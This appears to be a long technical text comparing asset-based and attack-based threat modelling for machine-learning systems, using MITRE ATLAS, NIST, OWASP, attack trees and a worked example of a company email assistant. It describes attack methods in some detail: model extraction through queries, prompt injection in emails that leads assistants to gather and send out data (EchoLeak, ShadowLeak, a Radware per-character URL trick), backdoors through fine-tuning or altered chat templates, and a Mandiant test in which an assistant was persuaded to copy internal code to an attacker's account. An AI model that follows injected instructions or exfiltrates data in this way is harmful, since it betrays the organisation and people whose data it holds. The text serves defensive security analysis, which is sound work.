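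The useful finding is that nothing protects the labels. STRIDE prompted the analyst to look for tampering, but the analyst also had to know the order in which the readings are signed and labelled. Shostack's point about the bank applies here too, because the analyst started from an asset and still needed a model of the system.

On the advertisement platform, adding items is easier for an attacker than changing existing labels, which would require breaking in or getting help from a reviewer. A signature would only confirm which advertiser uploaded an image. Both systems have the same type of asset and the same STRIDE threats, but they would need different defences.

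### Another method called STRIDE-AI

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) also use the name *STRIDE-AI*, but for a different method, aimed at generative AI. Asset discovery is one of its six phases, but the threat modelling is system-based. The team considers the six threat types at each trust boundary in its diagram.

They also give each type a new meaning. Spoofing means impersonating a model, for instance by offering free access to a well-known chatbot and recording what people type. Tampering means poisoning the data or the model, and repudiation means losing the record of where an output came from. Information disclosure means recovering training data through queries, and denial of service means exhausting computing resources. Elevation of privilege means bypassing the model's safety training.

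The two methods can therefore classify the same event differently. Mauri and Damiani define authorisation as letting only authorised parties submit inputs and receive outputs. A paying customer who persuades a chatbot to ignore its safety rules hasn't violated that property, but in the 2026 method this is the standard case of elevation of privilege. A team that reports a "STRIDE-AI analysis" should say which method it used.

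### ThreatFinderAI

In STRIDE-AI, an expert links assets to threats by hand. von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, object that this is hard to scale and to keep up to date when the system changes. Their tool, ThreatFinderAI, looks up the threats automatically. Besides testing it with seven users, they tried it at a legal advisory company that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. The procedure has seven steps:

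1. The team defines what the system is for and chooses a key asset and a security property. The law firm chose customer data and confidentiality. Integrity mattered less because an adviser would check every letter, and availability mattered less because staff could still write letters by hand.
2. The team draws the system. The tool supplies 72 symbols for AI assets, which its developers took from an inventory by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The drawing should cover the whole life cycle, including the data collection behind a model that somebody else trained.
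3. The tool reads the assets from the symbols. It found ten in the law firm's drawing and displayed the four that were relevant to confidentiality: customer information, case files, the prompt and the output.
4. The tool looks up threats to these assets in a graph built from ENISA's threat list, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange, a guide to AI security from the OWASP Foundation. The firm's architect chose the OWASP material, and the tool suggested six threats to the customer information.
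5. The team decides which threats apply. The architect excluded those from the development stage, since the firm would not train a model on customer data. This left three: customer data could leak through the prompt, sensitive data could appear in the output, or somebody could steal customer data from the existing database.
6. The team chooses protective measures, again with suggestions from the catalogues. The firm considered removing personal details from prompts, logging inputs and outputs, and having staff review each letter.
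7. The team estimates the losses that the residual risks could cause. This step is optional for a team that only wants to improve its design.

The first three steps are asset-based, though they depend on a system diagram. The fourth is attack-based, because the threats come from catalogues and the assets only determine which entries the team sees. The team's early choices also narrow the results. Prompt injection is not among the law firm's three threats, although the model would read case files from an outside service. If the adviser missed instructions hidden in a case file, they might lead the model to reveal customer data in a letter.

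### How precise is the look-up?

The first version of the tool described in Sharif's *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (2023) used ENISA's asset categories to link assets to threats. ENISA places every asset in one of six categories, which closely match those of Mauri and Damiani, and lists the categories that each threat affects. The tool found the asset's category, returned all threats that affect that category and let the user filter them by security property.

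Looking up threats by asset type is quick but coarse. The archive of past advertisements and a newly uploaded image are both data, so the program would return the same threats for both, even though an attacker can do different things to them. The later version also lets users filter by life-cycle stage, which helps separate threats to training data from threats to new inputs.

The categories also produce an odd result for data poisoning. The entry that Sharif reproduces lists processes, tools and the model as affected assets, but not data. If a team marked only its training archive, the first version would not return data poisoning until the team added the model to the drawing. This is a good reason to draw the whole system, even when the team is worried about only one asset.

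*Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (Wäspi, 2025), a later project at the same university, describes an extension of ThreatFinderAI that needs only a data-flow diagram. A language model retrieves relevant passages from a knowledge base and suggests threats, and a separate step checks the suggestions. This moves the tool towards system-based analysis, though its information about threats still comes from the knowledge base.

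### How much of the objection remains

Shostack is right that a list of assets doesn't lead to threats on its own, but his objection doesn't rule out methods that add threat or attack information to the list. STRIDE-AI adds threat categories, and ThreatFinderAI adds attack catalogues, much as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add attack descriptions.

A software diagram, like a list of assets, names parts of a system, such as "model" or "training data", but not the threats to them, which is why teams that start from diagrams use STRIDE. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) is a similar aid for language models. It offers eight prompts, including prompt injection, hallucination, training issues and over-reliance on the model. A team applies them to each part of its diagram that contains or calls a language model.

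Shostack's argument about effort is harder to answer. STRIDE-AI and ThreatFinderAI both need a diagram as well as a list of assets, so a team that already has a good diagram may gain little from listing its assets too. A team that trains its own model is likely to gain more, because its diagram may leave out training data, labels and test results. PHANTOM-B wouldn't fully cover those gaps, since Shostack wrote it for teams that use language models and deliberately left out threats to teams that train them.

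## How does an attack-based analysis of a machine-learning system work?

A team that starts from attacks needs a list of them and has to break each one into steps small enough to check, but it doesn't have to decide first what it values. Most teams take the list from a published catalogue and can use an attack tree to work out the steps. For some attacks, research papers also state assumptions about the attacker that are precise enough to measure a system against.

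### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both are matrices in which each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that stage, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that goal. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, counts 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK. Those 14 include initial access, lateral movement (getting from one machine to another) and exfiltration (taking data out). The other two are specific to AI. "AI model access" covers access ranging from sending queries to holding the weights, and "AI attack staging" covers preparations such as training a copy of the model or building a backdoor.

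ATLAS also contains case studies that show how attackers combine techniques. In a 2020 case, Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The testers queried the model until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused, all without touching the real model's code.

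Since September 2025, the catalogue has also graded the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

By these definitions, the Microsoft exercise counts as a demonstration. The grade applies to the technique in general, so a team still has to find out whether a "realized" attack would work on its own system.

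The May 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS has 101 techniques, or about 170 entries counting sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, so the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques grew by about half in eight months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes a new version every month, so a team should record which release it used.

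ATLAS alone is rarely enough, because attackers often have to break into ordinary computers before they reach the model. ATT&CK is much larger, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company systems in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques and found official cross-references to ATLAS for only 33. Industrial systems may need a third catalogue. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses three separate MITRE matrices to describe one incident, in which an intruder moves through a network, blinds the model that should detect intrusions and then disrupts a physical process.

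### How NIST and OWASP sort the same attacks

*Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), describes how NIST classifies attacks on machine learning in its catalogue AI 100-2 E2025. NIST first separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones. It then sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage availability, integrity or privacy, misuse the system, or compromise its supply chain. NIST also describes attackers by their access to the system and their knowledge of it.

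OWASP publishes short lists of the most serious risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications has ten entries, as does the list for agents it released in December 2025. The language-model list is easy to use, but Kiribuchi and colleagues note that it contains little about what an attacker must be able to do. It is also of limited use to a team working on an image classifier.

The differences are easiest to see with prompt injection, using the guide's comparison:

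| Catalogue | Main arrangement | Where prompt injection appears |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's aim at each stage | Four entries: prompt injection, jailbreaking, extracting the system's hidden instructions, and poisoning documents that the model retrieves |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Type of system, then the attacker's objective | Six entries, including indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs and prompt extraction |
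| OWASP's 2025 language-model list | The most serious risks | The top entry, with leaks of hidden instructions listed separately |

Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise NIST for repetition. Model poisoning, for instance, has three identifiers, so a team that counts entries could treat one attack as three. But NIST's sorting by objective helps a team that already has a list of assets. If the advertisement platform's team is worried about its archive leaking, it can go straight to the attacks on privacy. In ATLAS, it would have to look through several stages of an attack.

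According to the guide, some attacks were missing from the catalogues in mid-2025. Neither ATLAS nor NIST had an entry for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker uses further training to remove a model's safeguards. ATLAS also had no entry for Rowhammer, which changes values in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells.

### Attack trees

A catalogue entry names a method, but an attacker usually has several ways to reach the same goal. An attack tree shows these alternatives. The attacker's goal is at the root and branches into smaller goals, ending in leaves that are actions somebody could take. The attacker must achieve all the smaller goals under an AND node, but only one of those under an OR node.

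Suppose a seller of banned goods wants a copy of the advertisement filter to practise on. The costs here are invented:

- Obtain a working copy of the filter (OR)
  - Steal the file of weights (AND)
    - Get an engineer's password: $3,000
    - Get past the second login check: $10,000
  - Rebuild the filter from its verdicts (AND)
    - Get enough advertiser accounts (OR)
      - Buy existing accounts: $1,500
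      - Open new accounts: $2,500
    - Submit images and record the verdicts: $5,000
    - Train a copy on the results: $1,000
  - Bribe an employee who has the file: $50,000

To find the cheapest attack, the analyst works up from the leaves. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches:

cost(OR) = min(c₁, …, cₙ)

cost(AND) = c₁ + … + cₙ

The accounts cost min(1,500, 2,500) = $1,500, so rebuilding the filter costs 1,500 + 5,000 + 1,000 = $7,500. Stealing the file costs 3,000 + 10,000 = $13,000. The cost at the root is min(13,000, 7,500, 50,000) = $7,500.

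Now suppose the platform limits uploads so that the attacker needs ten times as many accounts. The accounts then cost $15,000, and rebuilding the filter costs $21,000. But the cost at the root rises only to $13,000, because stealing the file is now cheaper than rebuilding the filter. A stricter upload limit would not raise the root cost further, so the next improvement should be better protection for the file.

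The same method works with feasibility grades. If 0 means very hard and 3 means easy, an OR node takes the grade of its easiest branch and an AND node takes the grade of its hardest.

The result depends on the analyst identifying every branch. A missing branch at an OR node may make the analysis overestimate the attack's cost, because the attacker could have a cheaper alternative. A missing branch at an AND node may make it underestimate the cost, because the attack requires another step. The root must also state the attacker's goal precisely. Copying a model through queries produces one that behaves similarly, which is enough for practising disguises but not for recovering the original weights.

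The tree also combines the two approaches. Its root concerns an asset, the model, while the branches come from known attacks.

### Generating trees from source code

Drawing such trees by hand takes time and expertise. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Amazon Web Services that uses language-model agents to generate trees from an application's source code. One agent reads the code and describes the application. Another writes threats in a fixed form, stating who the attacker is, what access they have, what they do and what harm follows. An agent then draws a tree for each threat. A program matches every step to a known technique, and a further agent proposes mitigations. Users can correct the results at three points.

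The tool is system-based until it matches attacks to the catalogue. The language model proposes attacks from the application's description, and the tool then names each attack step after a technique in the catalogue. To do this, it converts the step and every technique's description into vectors and picks the technique whose vector points in the most similar direction.

In one example, an insider with database permissions copies personal data out of a chatbot's conversation history. The program matched the search through the history to a technique called "Chat Messages", which was reasonable. But it also matched the insider's existing permissions to "Serverless Execution", even though having a permission isn't an action.

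Leo and colleagues tested the tool on seven sample applications and had a panel of language models score the results, with human experts as a further check. The tool produced 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threats, trees and mitigations scored between 0.63 and 0.68, but the panel accepted only 29% of the technique matches. When the same language model did the whole job in a single call, the panel accepted 63% of its matches, although the output covered less. Matching by text similarity therefore seems to be the weak point. The program was meant to leave a step unmatched if no technique was similar enough, but at the chosen threshold it did so for only one of 1,585 steps.

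The poor matches harmed the mitigations less than one might expect, probably because the agent also sees the tree and the application's description. Poor matches would matter more to a team that wanted to count the techniques that threaten its systems. The tests used ATT&CK, not ATLAS, so they don't show how well the tool would label attacks on a model itself.

### The attacker assumptions of research papers

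Researchers who study a single attack often define the attacker mathematically. For image classifiers, the usual assumption is the one described earlier, in which the attacker may move an input x by at most a distance ε. With n test images xᵢ and correct labels yᵢ, robust accuracy is

RA(ε) = (1/n) · #{i : F(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε}

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if no permitted change can make the classifier F misclassify it. Robust accuracy has an exact value, which researchers can bound from above and below. Suppose they search for harmful changes to 1,000 images and find them for 300. Robust accuracy is then at most 70%. If they can also prove that no permitted change would work on 550 of the images, it is at least 55%. Another group can test a different defence with the same ε and compare the results.

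For prompt injection, it is much harder to say which changes the attacker may make. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, divide what a language model reads into the system's instructions s, the user's message u and other data d, such as web pages and emails. The attacker writes a text x of k tokens (words or parts of words) into u or d, and knows roughly what kind of system it is but not its exact instructions. The attacker's best possible success rate is

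sup Pr[the response R achieves the attacker's objective O], over all x ∈ Vᵏ

Here V is the model's vocabulary, and "sup" means the highest rate that any text could reach or approach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. Nobody can search them all, so researchers can report only the best attack they have found.

An attack success rate is easy to misread. In LLMail-Inject, a public prompt-injection competition, 2,027 of 148,514 distinct submissions (1.4%) achieved their objective. That rate counts everything people tried, including their failures, but an attacker who has found one text that works can reuse it.

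These definitions leave out most of the system around the model. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) points out that proofs about small changes to inputs don't cover copying the model, misuse or a compromised supply chain. The definitions also don't show how much harm a successful attack would do. For example, in a test by the security company Mandiant, reported in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), testers persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it access to an outside GitHub account they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal code there, because it had permission to read the code and GitHub was an approved destination.

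A prompt-injection benchmark could measure how often such a story misleads the assistant. But the company could prevent the loss without improving the model, by approving only its own GitHub accounts instead of the whole site.

### Working through one attack

Suppose the advertisement team chooses the attack from the Microsoft case study. The team breaks the attack into steps, finds where each step would happen in its own design, and looks for the weakness that makes that step possible.

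| Step | ATLAS tactic | Place in the design | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open advertiser accounts | Resource development | Registration page | The platform hardly checks new clients |
| Submit images and record the verdicts | AI model access | Upload form and verdict notice | Clients can upload without limit and get an immediate verdict |
| Train a copy of the filter | AI attack staging | The attacker's own computer | The verdicts contain enough information to imitate the filter |
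| Find disguises that fool the copy | AI attack staging | The attacker's own computer | The copy and the filter make similar mistakes |
| Upload a disguised advertisement | Defense evasion | Filter and publishing code | One "allowed" verdict is enough for publication |

The third and fourth steps can't be observed from the platform. A team that looked only at its own diagram could easily miss them, because the diagram doesn't show the attacker's copy. The team can still interfere with these steps by changing what the attacker learns from the verdicts.

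To decide whether the attack is in scope, the team checks whether an attacker could complete every step, which is possible if all the weaknesses in the table exist. If the platform published nothing without a human reviewer's approval, a disguise would also have to fool the reviewer, and the team might rule out this version of the attack. As in the Intel method, it should record the step that fails, in case the platform later drops the reviews.

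The fourth weakness is an assumption, but the team can test it. The team could build a copy of the filter from, say, 20,000 of its verdicts, find disguises that fool the copy, and count how many also fool the filter. If hardly any do, the attack is much less of a concern, though a better copy might change the result.

### Grading feasibility from evidence

Two analysts could easily disagree about whether a weakness is serious enough to put an attack in scope. Huang and colleagues note that ATLAS supplies techniques and mitigations but no procedure for judging a particular system, and they propose one. An assessor inspects evidence such as configuration files and scan results, and gives each of 62 security controls a score from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). The controls determine the strength of each ATLAS mitigation:

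strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control)

For example, limiting the rate of queries might require a cap on uploads (which scores 2) and either a check for linked accounts (0) or verified payment details (3). The mitigation's strength is then min(2, max(0, 3)) = 2.

For each technique, some mitigations are core and the rest are optional. These rules then give the attack's feasibility:

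| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | No core mitigation has strength 0, but one has strength 1 or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | All core mitigations have at least 2 and all optional ones at least 1, but the condition for 0 isn't met |
| 0 (lowest) | All core mitigations have strength 3 and all optional ones at least 2 |

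Huang and colleagues suggest access control and query limits as core mitigations against copying a model, and monitoring as an optional one. If the advertisement platform has access control of strength 2 but no query limits or monitoring, the feasibility of copying its model is 3. Adding query limits of strength 2 lowers it to 2, and then adding basic monitoring lowers it to 1.

Under these rules, an attack gets the highest feasibility rating if a single core mitigation is missing, however strong the others are. In an attack tree, by contrast, the defender can stop an attack at an AND node by blocking a single step. The rules are a sensible precaution if no control works perfectly, but they may overstate the danger when one control makes the attack impossible.

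The researchers used an automated solver to prove that the program always gives an answer and that strengthening a control never increases an attack's feasibility. People still choose the core mitigations and the controls that support them, and the proofs can't show that they chose well. The researchers also assessed five open-source projects, then raised selected controls to the highest score and repeated the calculation. In KServe, a system for running trained models, the number of techniques with feasibility 0 rose from 2 to 9, but the highest risk stayed the same because some core mitigations were still missing. Nobody attacked the projects to check the grades.

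They also gave every attack the same impact, 2 out of 3, because the code of a public project doesn't show what its users rely on it for. In actual use, the system's owner would have to supply the impacts, which can't be taken from the catalogue. This step is the asset-based part of the method.

### Tests, shared names and recorded cases

Attack-based analysis is easy to turn into tests because each entry describes something to try. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the ATLAS project has developed scripts for rehearsing attacks, starting with prompt injection against companies' chatbots. A team can also check whether its logs would reveal the attacks in the catalogue. CyberDefenders reports that most teams don't record model queries in a way that would reveal someone copying the model, so the advertisement platform's team might miss the second step in the table above.

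Common names help people work together. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that teams without common names often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. Common names also let analysts combine many cases. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity to ATT&CK, and found AI use across all 14 of its tactics. These cases involved attackers using AI, but analysts could use ATLAS to record attacks on machine-learning systems in the same way.

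Recorded cases can also help a team persuade others that a weakness matters. An engineer who worries about retraining the filter on clients' uploads can point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public in 2016. Users sent it abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Unlike Tay, the advertisement platform has reviewers who check the labels, so the engineer would still need to show that a harmful image could get past them.

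## What do the two approaches find on the same system?

Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant built on a language model from an outside supplier. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches the firm's documents and incoming email, adds the passages it finds to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model. It can also send email, and staff can let it answer routine messages by itself. The prompt can therefore mix text from employees, the firm's own files and emails from strangers, whereas each image that reached the advertisement filter came from a single advertiser.

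### Starting from the assets

The table applies Intel's eight asset types to the assistant and considers two attackers: an outsider who can only send the firm email, and a malicious employee with an ordinary account.

| Asset type | In the assistant | Outsider | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The whole prompt: the firm's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages | Contribute | Contribute |
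| Outputs | Answers, and actions such as sending an email | Partially inspect, influence | Partially inspect, influence |
| Output details | The sources listed under an answer | None | Partially inspect |
| Dataset | The searchable documents and mailbox | Contribute | Partially inspect, contribute |
| Model parameters | The weights, which the supplier keeps | Indirectly inspect | Indirectly inspect |
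| Monitoring criteria | The rules that raise an alarm | None | None |
| Monitoring results | The logs of prompts and answers | Influence | Influence |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as how many passages to retrieve | None | None |

The most important entry is the outsider's ability to contribute to the inputs. Outsiders choose every word of their own emails but can't see the rest of the prompt, so they supply only part of it, as the author of a tool description does. They don't have to break into anything, because the firm publishes its email address and wants people to write to it.

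The company assistant that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analyse also searches email. Their table lists only reading and writing as things an attacker might do to the company's documents and email, so it is easy to overlook that an outsider might add text. If the mailbox accepts messages from outside the company, a stranger can add text to it despite access controls. The analyst therefore has to ask separately who can add to each asset.

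The dependencies between assets then show what the outsider could gain. The documents feed the prompt, the prompt shapes the output, and the output may be an email to the outsider. The table doesn't show that a language model may follow instructions in the text it reads, so the team still needs an attack description for that. The software developer Simon Willison's shorter rule for the same danger, the "lethal trifecta", is that a system is exposed if it combines access to private data, contact with malicious text and a way to send data out, as this assistant does.

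### Starting from an attack

A team that starts from attacks might pick prompt injection leading to data theft. MITRE's ATLAS has a technique for each main step. *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* covers getting the attacker's text into the system, for example by email or through a service desk, where it may remain for a long time and affect several users. *Indirect* covers the injection itself, when the model takes in that text from a source such as a database or website. *AI Agent Tools* covers making the assistant fetch data with its tools, and *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers making it send the data out with them. Finding the target adds a fifth step.

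| Step | Place in the design | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Find out that an assistant reads the mailbox | Mail system | The assistant answers some messages by itself |
| Send an email that contains instructions | Mail system and search index | The index includes mail from strangers |
| Get the model to follow the instructions | The supplier's model | The model doesn't reliably separate instructions from other text |
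| Make the assistant collect documents | Document store | The assistant can search far more than any one task needs |
| Make the assistant send them to the attacker | Email tool | It can write to any address without approval |

So both teams find the theft. The attack-based team also gets a better idea of how it would unfold, because it can draw on similar attacks that people have carried out. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes an exercise in which researchers at the security company Zenity built a customer-service agent that read an inbox and sent email, then attacked it in 14 steps. In the first ten, they found out that an agent was reading the inbox, that it could send email, and which customer data it could reach. In the last four, they wrote the final prompt, collected the data and had the agent email it to them. Microsoft, whose software they had used to build the agent, blocked their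 prompts, but MITRE warns that other prompts may still work.

The asset table records that outsiders can see some outputs, but few readers would guess from it that an attacker might use the replies to work out which tools the assistant has. Knowing this, the firm can look for the several odd emails that the attacker has to send before the theft.

Data can also leave real systems by other routes. In EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email caused the assistant to gather a user's data and put it into a web request that the attacker could observe. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. A firm that restricted only its assistant's email tool would still be exposed if the assistant's answers could load links or images. ShadowLeak worked in a similar way on ChatGPT's Deep Research when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request came from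 OpenAI's servers, so a firm monitoring only its own browsers and computers might not see it.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which covers both cases, every component can look legitimate in isolation. Analysts who look for a fault at each step may not find one, because mail systems are supposed to accept mail and search tools are supposed to return documents. To fill in the last column of the step table, they should ask whether an attacker could use the step even if it works as intended.

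The asset-based team has an advantage when attackers vary the last step. MITRE reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from constructing web addresses that could carry stolen data. Researchers at Radware then gave ChatGPT a list of ready-made addresses, one for each character, and had it spell out the data by opening them in turn. A team working through the catalogue has to check this as another variant. In the Intel scheme, the requirement is still that the attacker can observe some output. The team does have to recognise that opening a web address is an output, but the scheme makes this easier by listing tool actions under that type.

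### The firm starts training on its email

Suppose the firm now pays the supplier to fine-tune the model on the firm's past email, so that the assistant's replies sound more like those of its staff. The training data becomes part of the system, and an outsider can contribute to it, which meets the first requirement of the backdoor attack. The team had ruled this attack out because it assumed the supplier kept backdoors out of the original model, and because nobody outside the firm could reach any other training data. It recorded these reasons, and now only has to update the footprint and run the matching again, without another study of backdoors.

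The second requirement is that the attacker can make limited changes to the inputs. The outsider can only contribute to the prompt, and under Intel's rules this doesn't imply the ability to make limited changes. A program that applied the rules strictly would therefore reject the attack, even though an outsider can easily put a trigger phrase in an email. This problem didn't arise for the advertisement filter because the advertiser supplied the whole input.

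Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues are inconsistent about what control over a part means for the whole. They treat full control over a tool's description as the ability to contribute to the whole prompt, but full control over some of the raw data as the ability to make limited changes to the whole dataset. The simplest fix is to check the attack's requirement against the component that carries the trigger. Here that component is the email, which the outsider fully controls, so the backdoor attack comes into scope.

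The dataset needs similar care because Intel's "dataset" type includes both training data and the documents that an assistant searches. If the team had recorded only that outsiders can contribute to "the dataset", the program could have marked the backdoor as feasible before any training took place.

Outsiders have poisoned training data through an open channel before. In one of MITRE's case studies, somebody uploaded altered copies of a ransomware program to a platform that supplied data for malware detectors. Several security vendors then began classifying the files as that ransomware, although most of the files wouldn't run. This was ordinary poisoning without a trigger, but the attacker needed only the ability to contribute to the platform.

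How practical the backdoor would be depends on what the training examples contain. If the firm trains on the full text of every message, the outsider writes whole examples. If it trains on pairs of messages and replies, the outsider writes only the message and would have to get an employee to write a harmful reply. The capability is "contribute" in both cases, so the team has to check what the examples contain after the matching.

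Fine-tuning also creates a privacy problem, because anyone who can question the assistant can now indirectly inspect whatever the model has memorised of the firm's old email. An employee might recover messages that the search tool would never have shown them. The team can find this problem from the same update to the footprint, even if it was thinking only about backdoors.

The attack-based team could reach the same conclusions. If it had noted that the backdoor failed because outsiders couldn't reach any training data, it could find that note and reverse the decision. But it would have to search its notes on every attack for steps that failed for the same reason.

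### Counting the work

An example with invented numbers can show what determines how much work each approach takes. Work is measured here by the number of judgements an analyst makes. Each judgement is a decision about whether an attacker could carry out a particular step in a particular part of the infrastructure, or whether a particular weakness gives an attacker any capability over a particular asset type. The assistant runs in four places, or contexts: the mail system, the document store, the firm's own servers and the supplier's service. The team is assumed to have a list of 40 attacks with five steps each, and an existing security review that lists 30 weaknesses.

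Attack-based: 40 × 5 × 4 = 800 judgements

Asset-based: 30 × 8 = 240 judgements, plus 40 attack breakdowns

If each breakdown counts as one judgement, the asset-based total is 280, and other products can reuse 40 of those. For N attacks, the two approaches cost the same when

20N = 240 + N, so N = 240/19 ≈ 12.6

With 12 attacks or fewer, the attack-based analysis takes less work. From 13 upwards, the asset-based analysis does. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

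| Assumptions | Equation | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 20N = 240 + N | 13 |
| Each breakdown takes 10 judgements | 20N = 240 + 10N | 24 |
| The system has 60 weaknesses | 20N = 480 + N | 26 |
| The system has one context | 5N = 240 + N | 60 |
| Each attack has 8.25 steps | 33N = 240 + N | 8 |
| Each attack has 8.25 steps, of which 4.25 are new | 17N = 240 + N | 15 |

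To find the weakest requirement over training data alone, the Intel paper compared four ways of planting a backdoor. Ten judgements per breakdown is plausible, but at 20 the asset-based analysis would never catch up with the attack-based one on a single product. The figure for one context is probably too high, since a system that small would usually have fewer than 30 weaknesses.

The last two rows use real cases. Twelve consecutive case studies in MITRE's data, numbered 36 to 47, contain 99 steps, or 8.25 per case, but only 51 different techniques, or 4.25 per case. Nine of the twelve, for example, include writing a malicious prompt. An attack-based team that saved its judgements could therefore reuse an earlier one for almost half the steps. With reuse, the break-even point moves only from 13 to 15, even though real attacks have more steps than the five assumed here. But saved judgements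 aren't always safe to reuse, since a technique that fails in the mail system at one stage of an attack might work there at another.

The 240 judgements also don't include finding the 30 weaknesses. If the team has not yet done a security review, and one would take another 200 judgements, the break-even point rises to 24 attacks. The attack-based team would find some of the weaknesses as it worked.

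Later changes favour the asset-based team more clearly. When a new attack is published, the asset-based team does one breakdown, while the attack-based team makes 20 judgements. If the firm adds a fifth context, such as a calendar with eight weaknesses, the asset-based team makes 8 × 8 = 64 judgements there and the attack-based team checks 40 × 5 = 200 steps.

But the asset-based approach saves time by looking at each part of the system only once, which makes mistakes more serious. If nobody records that strangers' emails enter the prompt, the results will omit every attack that depends on this. An attack-based team returns to the mailbox with each new attack and has many chances to notice. It would be sensible to use some of the saved time to have a second person check the footprint.

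### Attackers who would have to work together

Under the matching rule, an attack can also count as feasible when no single attacker could carry it out. Suppose the assistant reads email only from registered clients, and a contractor prepares the examples for fine-tuning. The backdoor attack requires both access to the training data and the ability to email the assistant, and neither the contractor nor any client has both. If the team combines their capabilities into one footprint, the attack still counts as feasible.

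Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell analysts to record what each kind of attacker could do, but their published matching procedure searches a single combined footprint. A team can repair this by keeping a footprint AFᵢ for each attacker i and changing the rule:

t is in scope ⇔ ∃ i such that ∀ r ∈ R(t), ∃ c ∈ AFᵢ such that c satisfies r

At least one attacker must be able to meet all the requirements alone. Under this rule, the backdoor is out of scope for both the contractor and the client.

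Separate footprints can make a team too confident, because attackers can cooperate or take over each other's accounts. In a 2025 campaign that MITRE attributes to the Russian group APT28, attackers targeted Ukraine's security and defence sector with malicious email sent from an official account they had taken over. If a contractor could plausibly bribe a client, the firm should add a combined footprint for the two. It should also give the outsider an employee's capabilities wherever a stolen password would provide them. A contractor who chose a natural trigger, such as a product name that clients often mention, wouldn't need a client's help.

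### What is missing from the list

Matching can't find an attack that isn't on the list. Many freely available models come in a file that also contains a template, which assembles the prompt from its parts. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered such templates so that a trigger would add hidden instructions to the prompt. This worked on 18 models without any change to their weights. If the firm ran a downloaded model and its list included only backdoors planted through training, the footprint might correctly show that a stranger could have changed the template, but the program would have nothing to match it with.

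Published lists can lag behind new attacks. The researchers demonstrated the template attack in 2025, and MITRE added its case study in July 2026. The delay was similar for EchoLeak. It became public on 11 June 2025, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, and MITRE's case study is dated 30 June 2026. That delay mattered less because ATLAS already had a general entry for prompt injection, which a team could have used to find the same weakness.

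A catalogue of attacks on AI is also little help in finding ordinary faults. The assistant's logs contain every prompt, including passages from confidential documents and other people's email. If a configuration mistake let anyone on the internet read the logs, an outsider could copy them without sending the assistant a message.

The closest entry in MITRE's ATLAS is *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, which covers weaknesses in any program open to the internet, including databases. It applies to the log store, but a team would have to think of the log store first. ATT&CK doesn't show where copies of the firm's documents are stored either.

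The asset-based team has a better chance of finding the problem, because it has to ask who could read the monitoring results. It would find the problem while drawing up the footprint, before any matching, but only if it knew what the logs contain. In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' analysis of their own assistant, the monitoring row mentions tampering with logs and reading them for "security insights", but not the confidential text that prompt logs would hold.

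## How do they cope with unknown attacks, and with harm that has no attacker?

When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, the catalogue had 47 entries (30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques). By September 2025 it had 112. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives figures for November 2025 that add up to 140, and the May 2026 release has about 170. ATLAS grew by a little over one entry a month in its first four years and by about seven a month after that.

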